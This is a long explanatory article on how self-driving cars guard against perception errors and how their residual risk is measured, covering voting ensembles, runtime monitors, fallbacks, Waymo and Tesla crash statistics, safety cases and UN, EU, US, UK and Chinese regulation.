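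Real networks often make errors on the same images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports tests on small images of letters, digits and everyday objects. Even the most diverse networks, which differed in design, training data and starting values, had an error correlation of about 0.60. If two such networks each had a 1% error rate, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of images (0.01² + 0.60 × 0.01 × 0.99), roughly 60 times the rate for independent networks. Special training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the object worked better, though it did not make the errors independent.

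Gao and colleagues tested ways to combine three networks' traffic-sign predictions by voting. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the same GTSRB images, then used half of the 12,630 test images to set the voting weights and the other half to compare the methods. A majority vote picks the sign that at least two networks predict, or AlexNet's prediction if all three differ. A soft vote adds the networks' probabilities for each sign and picks the sign with the highest total. A weighted soft vote first multiplies each network's probabilities by its weight.

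Each network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score, in which an error that could cause a serious accident counts ten times as much as a minor one. The weights are 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet. EfficientNetB0's weight is more than the other two combined, so it decides any vote in which each network names only one sign. In a soft vote, which counts each network's confidence in every possible sign, the other two can outweigh EfficientNetB0 when its confidence is low.

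| Method | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote was less accurate than EfficientNetB0 alone. If the networks' errors had been independent, at least two networks would have been wrong on about 0.3% of the images, but the majority vote was wrong on 2.1%. The weighted soft vote did best, with six fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 in about 6,300 images. That advantage is uncertain, because on a new random split the weighted soft vote had only two fewer severe errors and three more minor ones.

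Voting helped more against deliberate attacks. With the stronger of two attack types at its milder setting, EfficientNetB0 made 118 severe errors and the weighted soft vote made 48, although the vote's accuracy was still only 62.2%.

Engineers could also use disagreement between the networks as an alarm. This requires enough computing power to run three networks, and it produces false alarms whenever the weakest network errs alone. It produces no alarm when all the networks miss the same sign, as the five detectors did in one of Vassilev and colleagues' road tests.

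### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A network's confidence scores are more useful to a planner if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. Engineers can compare the scores with the network's actual accuracy on images kept out of training, then rescale the scores to match. If answers scored at 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, the software treats 0.95 as 0.80. The correction applies only to conditions like those in the comparison images, so one based on clear weather may be wrong in glare.

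A standard classifier assigns every sign to one of its training classes, even a sign that belongs to none of them. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a classifier with 41 classes labelled two unfamiliar boards "direction" with confidences of 50% and 52%. A confidence threshold of 60% would reject both, but it would also reject some faded or distant signs that the classifier had read correctly.

Another check tests whether a sign's predicted class fits its shape and colour. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) trains a separate network to identify each of the three and flags combinations that do not match, such as a blue, round "stop sign". Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, a basic version ranks the unfamiliar one as more suspicious over 86% of the time. This check can't catch a 20 speed-limit sign misread as a 70, because the two have the same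 shape and colours.

How unfamiliar an image looks is also a poor guide to whether the detector has failed. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. When three standard checks screened out unfamiliar-looking images, the detector still found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the remaining images. The researchers then trained a network to predict when the detector would miss someone, by comparing the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the new network accepted. On photographs of rain, snow and fog, screening with this network raised the share found only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

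The predictor warns that the detector has probably missed someone, but it doesn't locate the person. The team set its false-alarm rate at 5%. At that rate, a camera recording 20 frames a second would produce one false alarm a second on average. Waiting for several warnings in a row would filter out brief warnings but delay the response to a real failure.

### Monitors that check the plan

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the car's behaviour as it drives. It may test each planned path against rules, such as the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or a ban on crossing a stop line at a red light. This can catch a path that runs a red light even though the detector identified the light correctly. But if the monitor uses the same detector as the planner, it will approve a path past a stop sign that the detector missed.

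*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön et al., 2026) presents a monitor that uses images to estimate how far the car is from breaking a rule. The monitor then uses conformal prediction to subtract a margin based on its errors in earlier examples. Suppose it estimates that the car is 3 metres beyond the minimum distance from a pedestrian, and 95% of its past overestimates were smaller than 2 metres. It can then certify with 95% confidence that the car is at least 1 metre beyond the minimum. One calibration covers a family of rules, so engineers can switch between those rules without retraining the monitor.

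The guarantee assumes that the road resembles the calibration examples. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares ways to relax this assumption. One works for changes in conditions up to a fixed limit, while another works for any change but gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

The margin also causes false alarms. If the car in the example really had 1.5 metres to spare and the monitor estimated this correctly, subtracting the 2-metre margin would give a negative result, and the car might brake even though it was obeying the rule. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should make the system safer without making it less available, and should intervene only when necessary.

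### Probing the planner with imaginary objects

As a safeguard, Pham and colleagues' method searches a low-resolution image again wherever an imaginary object would change the planner's decision. Their main test planner can maintain the car's speed, slow down or brake hard. It slows down if avoiding an object requires a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², and brakes hard if it requires at least 3.5 m/s².

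To stop before a stationary object, a car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at 1 m/s² if the object is about 96 metres away and at 3.5 m/s² if it is about 28 metres away. While the car keeps its speed, an unseen object anywhere in its path within the planner's 80-metre limit would therefore change the plan. Once the car is slowing down, only an unseen object within about 28 metres would change it. If the car is already braking hard, another object would not change the plan, so the system rechecks only the detections that justify the braking. It repeats the process if the new results change the action.

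The method helps most when the low-resolution search misses the object that should determine the action. In those frames, its action matched that of a full high-resolution search 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% for a single medium-resolution search that processed more pixels.

It also reduced false alarms. Averaged over three datasets, 64.0% of its braking episodes were necessary, compared with 55.1% for the full high-resolution search. However, it caught slightly fewer of the episodes in which the car had to brake (64.8% compared with 67.9%). In closed-loop simulation, unnecessary hard braking fell from 3.97 to 3.07 times per run.

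The method recovered only 24% to 45% of the relevant pedestrians and cyclists that the low-resolution search had missed. Higher resolution can't restore detail lost to glare. The tests covered braking for objects, not signs, but engineers could try the same approach with an imaginary stop sign or red light.

### Why stopping is not always safe

When a safeguard raises an alarm, the car needs a fallback manoeuvre. It can slow down, pull over or stop in its lane. Slowing down is often the least disruptive choice, and it also shortens the braking distance. Comfortable braking takes 32 metres from 50 km/h but about 12 metres from 30 km/h, so a car that recognises a stop sign only from 20 metres away can stop comfortably in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

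Stopping in a lane moves the danger to the traffic behind. Suppose a car stops just after a bend on a 100 km/h road, where following drivers can see it from only 80 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² will hit it at about 55 km/h. Pulling onto the shoulder avoids this, but the car has to change lanes using sensors it may have just flagged as unreliable. A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the original system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a slippery road that impairs both steering and the braking meant to compensate for it.

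A fallback such as pulling over can cause injury if the car's software misclassifies what has happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Even rare false alarms add up across a fleet. If false alarms caused one needless stop every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would make 200 such stops a week, some of them in junctions or fast traffic.

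### The supervising driver

In a Level 2 car, the driver is the fallback. Simulator studies commonly find that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to a takeover alarm, and longer if they are looking at a phone. A car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres in three seconds, more than its comfortable braking distance. If the car misses a stop sign, no alarm sounds, so the driver has to notice that the car is not slowing, which can take longer than responding to an alarm.

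Better automation can make drivers less likely to catch errors, because they pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. If a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 20, an error goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable but the driver then misses half of its errors, one still goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. These figures are invented, but NTSB crash investigations support the premise that drivers disengage for long periods.

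Cars can monitor a driver's eyes or hands, but a driver who is looking at the road may still be thinking about something else. Auto Express describes a rating scheme for Level 2 cars that also scores how well the car keeps its driver engaged, so excellent assistance alone can't earn a high rating. Drivers also need to know whether the system is on. DIGIT reports that, after road tests averaging 342 miles per car, the motoring organisation AAA called for clearer alerts when assistance features switch off.

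False alarms weaken supervision too. In autotrade.ie's *Survey reveals majority of drivers recognise life-saving benefits of ADAS*, 23% of respondents said that some assistance features could be distracting, irritating or intrusive. Awan reports Thatcham's view that drivers who lose confidence in speed assistance turn it off, which removes the safeguard.

### Remote staff

A driverless Level 4 car can send a remote worker video and a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and use the answer in its own plan. This works best when the car is stationary, since at 50 km/h it would travel about 70 metres while waiting five seconds for a reply. The car must also detect that it needs help, so it would not send a request if it missed a stop sign but had high confidence in its reading of the scene.

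A person judges a scene differently from the software, so their errors should be more independent of the software's. But remote workers see the road through the car's own cameras, so glare or dirt can mislead them too. In the Austin school-bus case, a remote worker in Michigan gave the wrong answer, which shows that a worker can also overrule a correct decision by the software.

Unnecessary requests for help take up staff time, and many cars may need help at once. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight workers are busy on average. Twenty workers can answer 40 requests a minute, so if half the cars send one in the same minute, the last car waits more than 12 minutes. A similar backlog formed during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The backlog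 left some of the cars blocking the road.

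## How can anyone show that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Even with good safeguards, some perception and planning errors will end in crashes, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a given car stays within that limit. A fleet's crash record shows how much harm its cars have done so far. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, gives reasons to expect the next version to be safe too.

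### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If the true risk of a death is p per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. If the risk were above 3/n, the chance of at least one death would have been more than 95%, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper limit of the risk at 95% confidence, which they call the rule of three.

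The death rate on US roads is slightly above one per 100 million vehicle miles. Setting 3/n equal to one in 100 million gives n = 300 million, so a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average driver.

Even a much safer car would often fail this test. A car with half the human risk would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 300 million miles, and would have a 22% chance of causing none. One death raises the required distance to 474 million miles, and two raise it to 630 million. If the car's true risk is only 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive about 7 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating any improvement.

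Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet could show that it does no worse by driving 14 million miles without such a crash.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo considers this too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, but it publishes its rates for more common outcomes next to a human benchmark.

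| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, whereas human drivers would be expected to have about 58 over the same distance. A count as small as 3 is uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% range, 8.8 crashes, would be 85% fewer than expected for human drivers.

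The improvement is largest at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles and Waymo's cars had 15. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, from an expected 169 to 88, and these collisions account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and does not publish fault, so the totals don't show how many drivers ran into a robotaxi that had braked for no reason. The count also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi, such as a collision between two cars behind one that has stopped suddenly.

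The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, it gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, applied the method to Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles.

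People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison does not use this correction and still shows a reduction of 82%, so under-reporting cannot explain most of the difference.

A more serious objection is that the human benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and cars much older than Waymo's. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that the robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

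The drivers' condition is harder to account for, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles but are involved in half of the injury crashes. The rate for everyone else would then be 3.77 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 2.1 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 68% below that. The true shares are unknown, so Waymo has shown that its cars crash less often than the average driver, but not how much less often than a sober, attentive one.

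The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo's total mileage is tiny compared with the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Waymo answers that the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes its fleet has had, not on its share of all driving. Waymo is right about injury crashes, but the objection is stronger for deaths and for conditions the fleet has rarely driven in, such as snow.

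Critics also point out that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag results show a similar reduction, which supports this reply.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes from the federal data for 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. In 64 of these, a Waymo car was driving without a human.

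Over about 50 million miles, this gave Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction is between about 59% and 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's benchmark, unlike a citywide average, gives extra weight to the busier districts where its cars drive. The IIHS result supports Waymo's overall claim, but the difference in San Francisco shows that the estimated benefit depends heavily on the method.

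### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla's statistics concern a Level 2 system with a human supervisor, and outsiders have far less data to check them with. In a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal call the company's safety claims misleading, relying largely on a May 2026 Reuters investigation. By their account, Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes".

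Their first objection is that Tesla compared different outcomes. For its own fleet, it counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but it compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category. It also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these two choices could matter. If tow-away crashes are twice as common as airbag crashes, and newer cars of any make crash 20% less than average, a Tesla that gained nothing from FSD would appear to crash 60% less than average, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A reported reduction of 85% would then mean a true reduction of 1 − 0.15/0.40, or about 62%. FSD would still help a great deal in this example, so the flaws leave Tesla's claim unproven but don't show that it is false.

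The other objections concern missing crashes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. A driver may take over from a car heading for trouble and crash more than five seconds later, but a 30-second window also includes crashes that had nothing to do with FSD. Tesla also collects its data over the mobile network, and its safety report acknowledges that poor coverage or damage to the car's communications can affect what it captures. The most violent crashes are the most likely to destroy the transmitter, so any resulting gap would make Tesla's safety figures look better.

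RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, describes a better baseline in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It used data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD Supervised, which largely removes the effect of the car's age and crash protection. However, drivers may still choose to switch the system on where driving is easy.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and its human supervisor together, so it would be weak evidence of how the software would perform in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

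### Few crashes, repeated violations

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly break the same traffic rule, because most violations don't cause a crash. A car that runs a stop sign hits someone only if another road user is in its path and neither can avoid the other.

Even a dangerous and obvious fault can have little effect on the overall rate of injury crashes. If Waymo's cars began to run one stop sign every 100,000 miles, and one in 100 of these violations injured someone, the rate would rise from the present 0.67 injury crashes per million miles to 0.77. That would still be 80% below the human benchmark.

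The absence of crashes is also weak evidence that a particular violation is harmless. Austin's school district counted 20 illegal passes of school buses by robotaxis. If none of them led to a collision, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as 14%, which would be unacceptable where children may be crossing. The 14% is the 95% upper confidence limit, found by solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, where p is the chance of a collision on each pass.

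An average also does not show who bears the risk. Fewer drunk-driving deaths are a benefit, but they do not compensate a child whom the software puts in new danger at a bus stop. A regulator can therefore accept that a fleet is safer than human drivers overall and still demand a recall.

### What an update does to old evidence

Crash statistics describe the software that was running when the miles were driven. Waymo pools all its releases, as researchers commonly do for other safety technologies, because splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes in each group. Recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown, but a less safe release can still go unnoticed in the average.

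Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every eight weeks, so that each release covers 40 million miles. If nobody dies during a release, the upper limit on its death rate, by the rule of three, is 7.5 per 100 million miles, several times the human rate. If an update doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes from 0.01 to 0.02 per million miles, the expected number per release would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, far too small a change to distinguish from chance.

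How much of the old evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed. Nearly all of it applies if engineers change only the voice that greets passengers. If they retrain the network that detects signs, the network's earlier record is a much weaker guide, and they have to repeat the tests that depend on it. Changes are harder to assess when they affect other parts of the system, as when a new prediction method made Waymo's older feature for clearing the way dangerous around school buses.

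Near misses and traffic violations are more frequent than crashes, so they can reveal a bad release sooner. Regulators call such measures leading indicators. The European Commission reports testing several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, in a paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs, an index of UN documents on vehicle rules. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

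These results support using close following as a warning sign. But when a car runs a stop sign on an empty road, there is no following distance or time to collision to measure, so the fleet's operator also needs to count broken traffic rules directly.

### Four standards for building the argument

Engineers cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving data before releasing a car, so they also have to show why they expect it to be safe. Four standards each cover part of this work.

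ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including software that does not do what its specification requires. A typical case is a failing chip that freezes the camera image. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine one of four safety integrity levels, from A to D, with the strictest development requirements at D. A driverless car has no driver who could step in, so many of its hazards are rated closer to level D.

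A camera can also work as designed and still miss a faded sign. ISO 21448 covers such cases, called functional insufficiencies, as well as foreseeable misuse. It sorts driving situations by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them, a scheme that suits sign recognition well.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean stop sign on a clear day | A stop sign behind a parked ambulance, which the detector recognises too late |
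| Unknown | An untested foreign sign that the detector happens to read correctly | A combination of shadow, sticker and angle that nobody has thought of and that hides the sign |

Engineers must shrink both unsafe areas. They search for unknown dangers through road driving, simulation and deliberate attacks. Once they find one, they can improve the detector, add a safeguard, or exclude the situation from the ODD.

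The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method that gives a rough estimate of how often errors will have causes not seen before. Suppose engineers log 400 missed signs and trace them to their causes, and 24 of these causes appear only once. The chance that the next missed sign will have a new cause is about 24/400, or 6%. If the car misses one sign in 100,000, it will miss about 0.6 signs per million because of new causes. The estimate holds only while the car drives in the same kinds of places, so moving to a new city makes it unreliable.

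ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to components that learn from data. For a sign detector, engineers have to specify which signs, distances and weather the training images must cover, check the labels, keep the test images separate, and watch for changes after release. The specification describes how to reduce errors but doesn't set an acceptable miss rate.

UL 4600 applies to the safety case for a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists subjects that the case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark and requires no particular technology. The list makes it harder to forget a hazard, but a careless assessor can still accept an incomplete argument because the standard leaves the quality of the evidence to people's judgement.

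### A safety case for stopping at stop signs

A safety case starts with a claim that evidence could disprove. "The car stops at stop signs" is too vague because it doesn't specify the conditions or how many failures are acceptable. A better version is "Within its operational design domain (ODD), this release fails to stop at no more than four of every million stop signs that apply to it."

The figure of four in a million needs its own justification. Suppose the company allows missed stops to add no more than 0.038 injury crashes per million miles, which is 1% of the human rate. If the car meets one stop sign per mile, and one in 100 missed stops causes an injury crash, the limit is 0.038/0.01 = 3.8 missed stops per million approaches. Apart from the human rate, the numbers in this example are invented.

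The engineers then split the main claim into smaller ones and give each a share of the permitted failures.

| Supporting claim | Failures allowed per million approaches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The planner receives the sign in time for comfortable braking | 2 | Map audits, and filmed approaches in rain, glare and traffic |
| The planner stops the car at the right line | 0.5 | Closed-loop tests with perfect sign data |
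| The computers and brakes carry out the plan | 0.5 | Fault analysis and hardware tests under ISO 26262 |
| Causes nobody has identified remain rare | 1 | Failure logs and an estimate of unknown causes |

To confirm the top claim directly, engineers need 3 / 0.000004 = 750,000 approaches without a failure, by the rule of three. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week completes that many in about a day. A claim about stop signs is therefore far easier to test than one about deaths, provided someone can count the failures.

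The first supporting claim is the weakest. Suppose the map lacks one stop sign in 1,000, and the camera misses one in 1,000 for the whole approach. If these failures are independent, both occur in one of every million approaches, which is within the limit of two per million. But signs missing from the map are often new or temporary, and a portable sign at roadworks may be low, tilted or half hidden by a van. If the camera misses one in 50 of the signs missing from the map, both sources fail in 20 of every million approaches, which is five times the limit for the entire case.

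To repair the argument, the engineers have to test the camera on unmapped signs alone. One approach in 1,000 is to such a sign, so to keep joint failures to two in a million, the camera can miss no more than one in 500 of them. By the rule of three, showing this takes 1,500 approaches to unmapped signs without a miss, and the fleet needs 1.5 million approaches in all to encounter that many.

Failures are also hard to count. If a sign isn't on the map and the camera doesn't detect it, the car's log looks like an ordinary drive along an open road. The company needs an independent way to find missed signs, such as having people review a random sample of video or checking a city's records of temporary signs. If reviewers would catch only half of the missed stops, finding none supports an upper limit on the failure rate twice as high as it would if they caught them all.

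The safety case for an end-to-end model is harder to divide into separate claims, because the model has no separate step where a planner receives the detected sign. Engineers can still test the top claim by counting how often the car stops, but they have less evidence about why it stops, and so less reason to expect it to stop somewhere new.

Critics of safety cases worry most that a company seeking approval has an incentive to collect supporting evidence and look no further. In a 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had fatally undermined its safety case. Supporters answer that a written argument at least gives an outsider something specific to challenge, such as the assumption about unmapped signs. This helps only if an assessor has the time, skill and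 access to look for the weak points.

### The UN regulation

Regulators have made the safety case central to international law on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two closely related texts in June 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one text, UN Regulation No. 185, binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and EU members, and they recognise each other's approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

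The binding regulation is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and will fail if more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

Both texts cover systems from Level 3 upwards and require them to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. This is a stricter standard than the average driver used in Waymo's benchmark. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, and monitor their cars after sale.

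The draft requires the system to obey traffic law and to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, as quoted by Sidley. It sets no detection distance, error rate or number of permitted violations. In session reports compiled in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

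This flexibility is justified because manufacturers could tune a car to pass a fixed set of tests, and no such set could cover every faded sign or unusual junction. But it also means that two authorities may accept different levels of risk from the same evidence. In one of the October 2026 papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has also identified requirements in the regulation that have no provision for assessing them.

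Two other papers from that month concern learned systems. Japan's proposes reviewing whether end-to-end models need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the models' decisions or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands' proposes auditing how companies manage their data, training and changes to AI models, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would make frequent improvements practical, but it would also mean relying more on the company's own judgement of whether an update has weakened the old evidence.

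### Approval in the European Union

The EU already has detailed approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022. Under these rules, a system may have to detect things such as traffic signs and road markings, and it must obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. The EU also lists stop, yield, speed-limit and school-zone signs among the elements manufacturers should use to develop test situations.

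Some requirements are numerical. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

The rule for turning across traffic applies where no more specific traffic rule exists. It assumes that an oncoming driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². A driver travelling at 50 km/h would then need about 53 metres to stop, a distance covered in 3.8 seconds at that speed. If the turning car must keep this margin until it has left the lane, the left turn described earlier needs a gap of about 8.3 seconds instead of 6. With 1,200 oncoming vehicles an hour, the average wait would rise from 13 seconds to 36.

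The EU rules also suggest an overall risk limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although a manufacturer may justify another measure. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show that its vehicles meet this limit. EU law has limited most such vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach that total. A manufacturer therefore cannot show on the road that it meets the limit before approval, and has to rely mainly on tests, simulation and argument.

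The EU is starting to ease the limit on numbers and intends to lift it first for automated valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out technical requirements for this use. The cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and their tests include giving way at junctions.

The rules also require each car to record which software version was running during a collision or emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can then count these events separately for each version, which addresses part of the problem of pooled data.

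Tesla's FSD Supervised is approved under different rules because it is a driver-assistance system. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the Netherlands approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says that a car with the system is not self-driving and the driver remains responsible. The approval is therefore no evidence that the software could obey signs and signals by itself.

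Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval individually. EU-wide approval needs votes from 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe* reports that a meeting on 5 May ended without a vote.

### Reporting instead of approval in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard specifically covers automated driving. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so the UN's safety-case approach does not fit easily with it. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN template, but the template's approval does not by itself change US law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

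NHTSA relies instead on defect investigations and on crash reports under its 2021 Standing General Order. A 2025 amendment raised the property-damage threshold for reporting, so the crashes in these reports now more closely resemble those reported to police. IIHS welcomes the closer match but considers the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars, partly because companies do not have to report their mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

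The order covers only crashes, so it does not require a report when a car breaks a traffic rule without hitting anything. Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to require reports of such violations, along with mileage, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a tool for comparing companies. That fairly describes its original purpose, but no other national database serves as a tool for comparing companies.

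US regulation is changing slowly. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and compliance with different states' laws. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace many state rules with a federal framework.

### The United Kingdom and China

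Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats safety and legality as separate tests. A self-driving car must travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A fleet with few crashes could therefore fail if it often ran stop signs. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either test and leaves the detailed requirements to secondary legislation.

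China is developing more detailed tests of whether self-driving cars obey traffic law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) describes a method from a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, which has 398 criteria covering 12 core driving tasks. Testers apply it in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and China has used it to evaluate cars in its Level 3 pilot. China is also preparing a national regulation that adds more specific provisions to the UN template.

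Before a car is on the road, testing it against a list of 398 criteria can reveal that it ignores a particular sign, which a general duty to obey the law cannot do. But developers can train for a fixed list, as they have for benchmarks, so the authorities would need to vary the signs, weather and traffic to learn whether the car follows the rule in general or only in the tests it was trained to pass.
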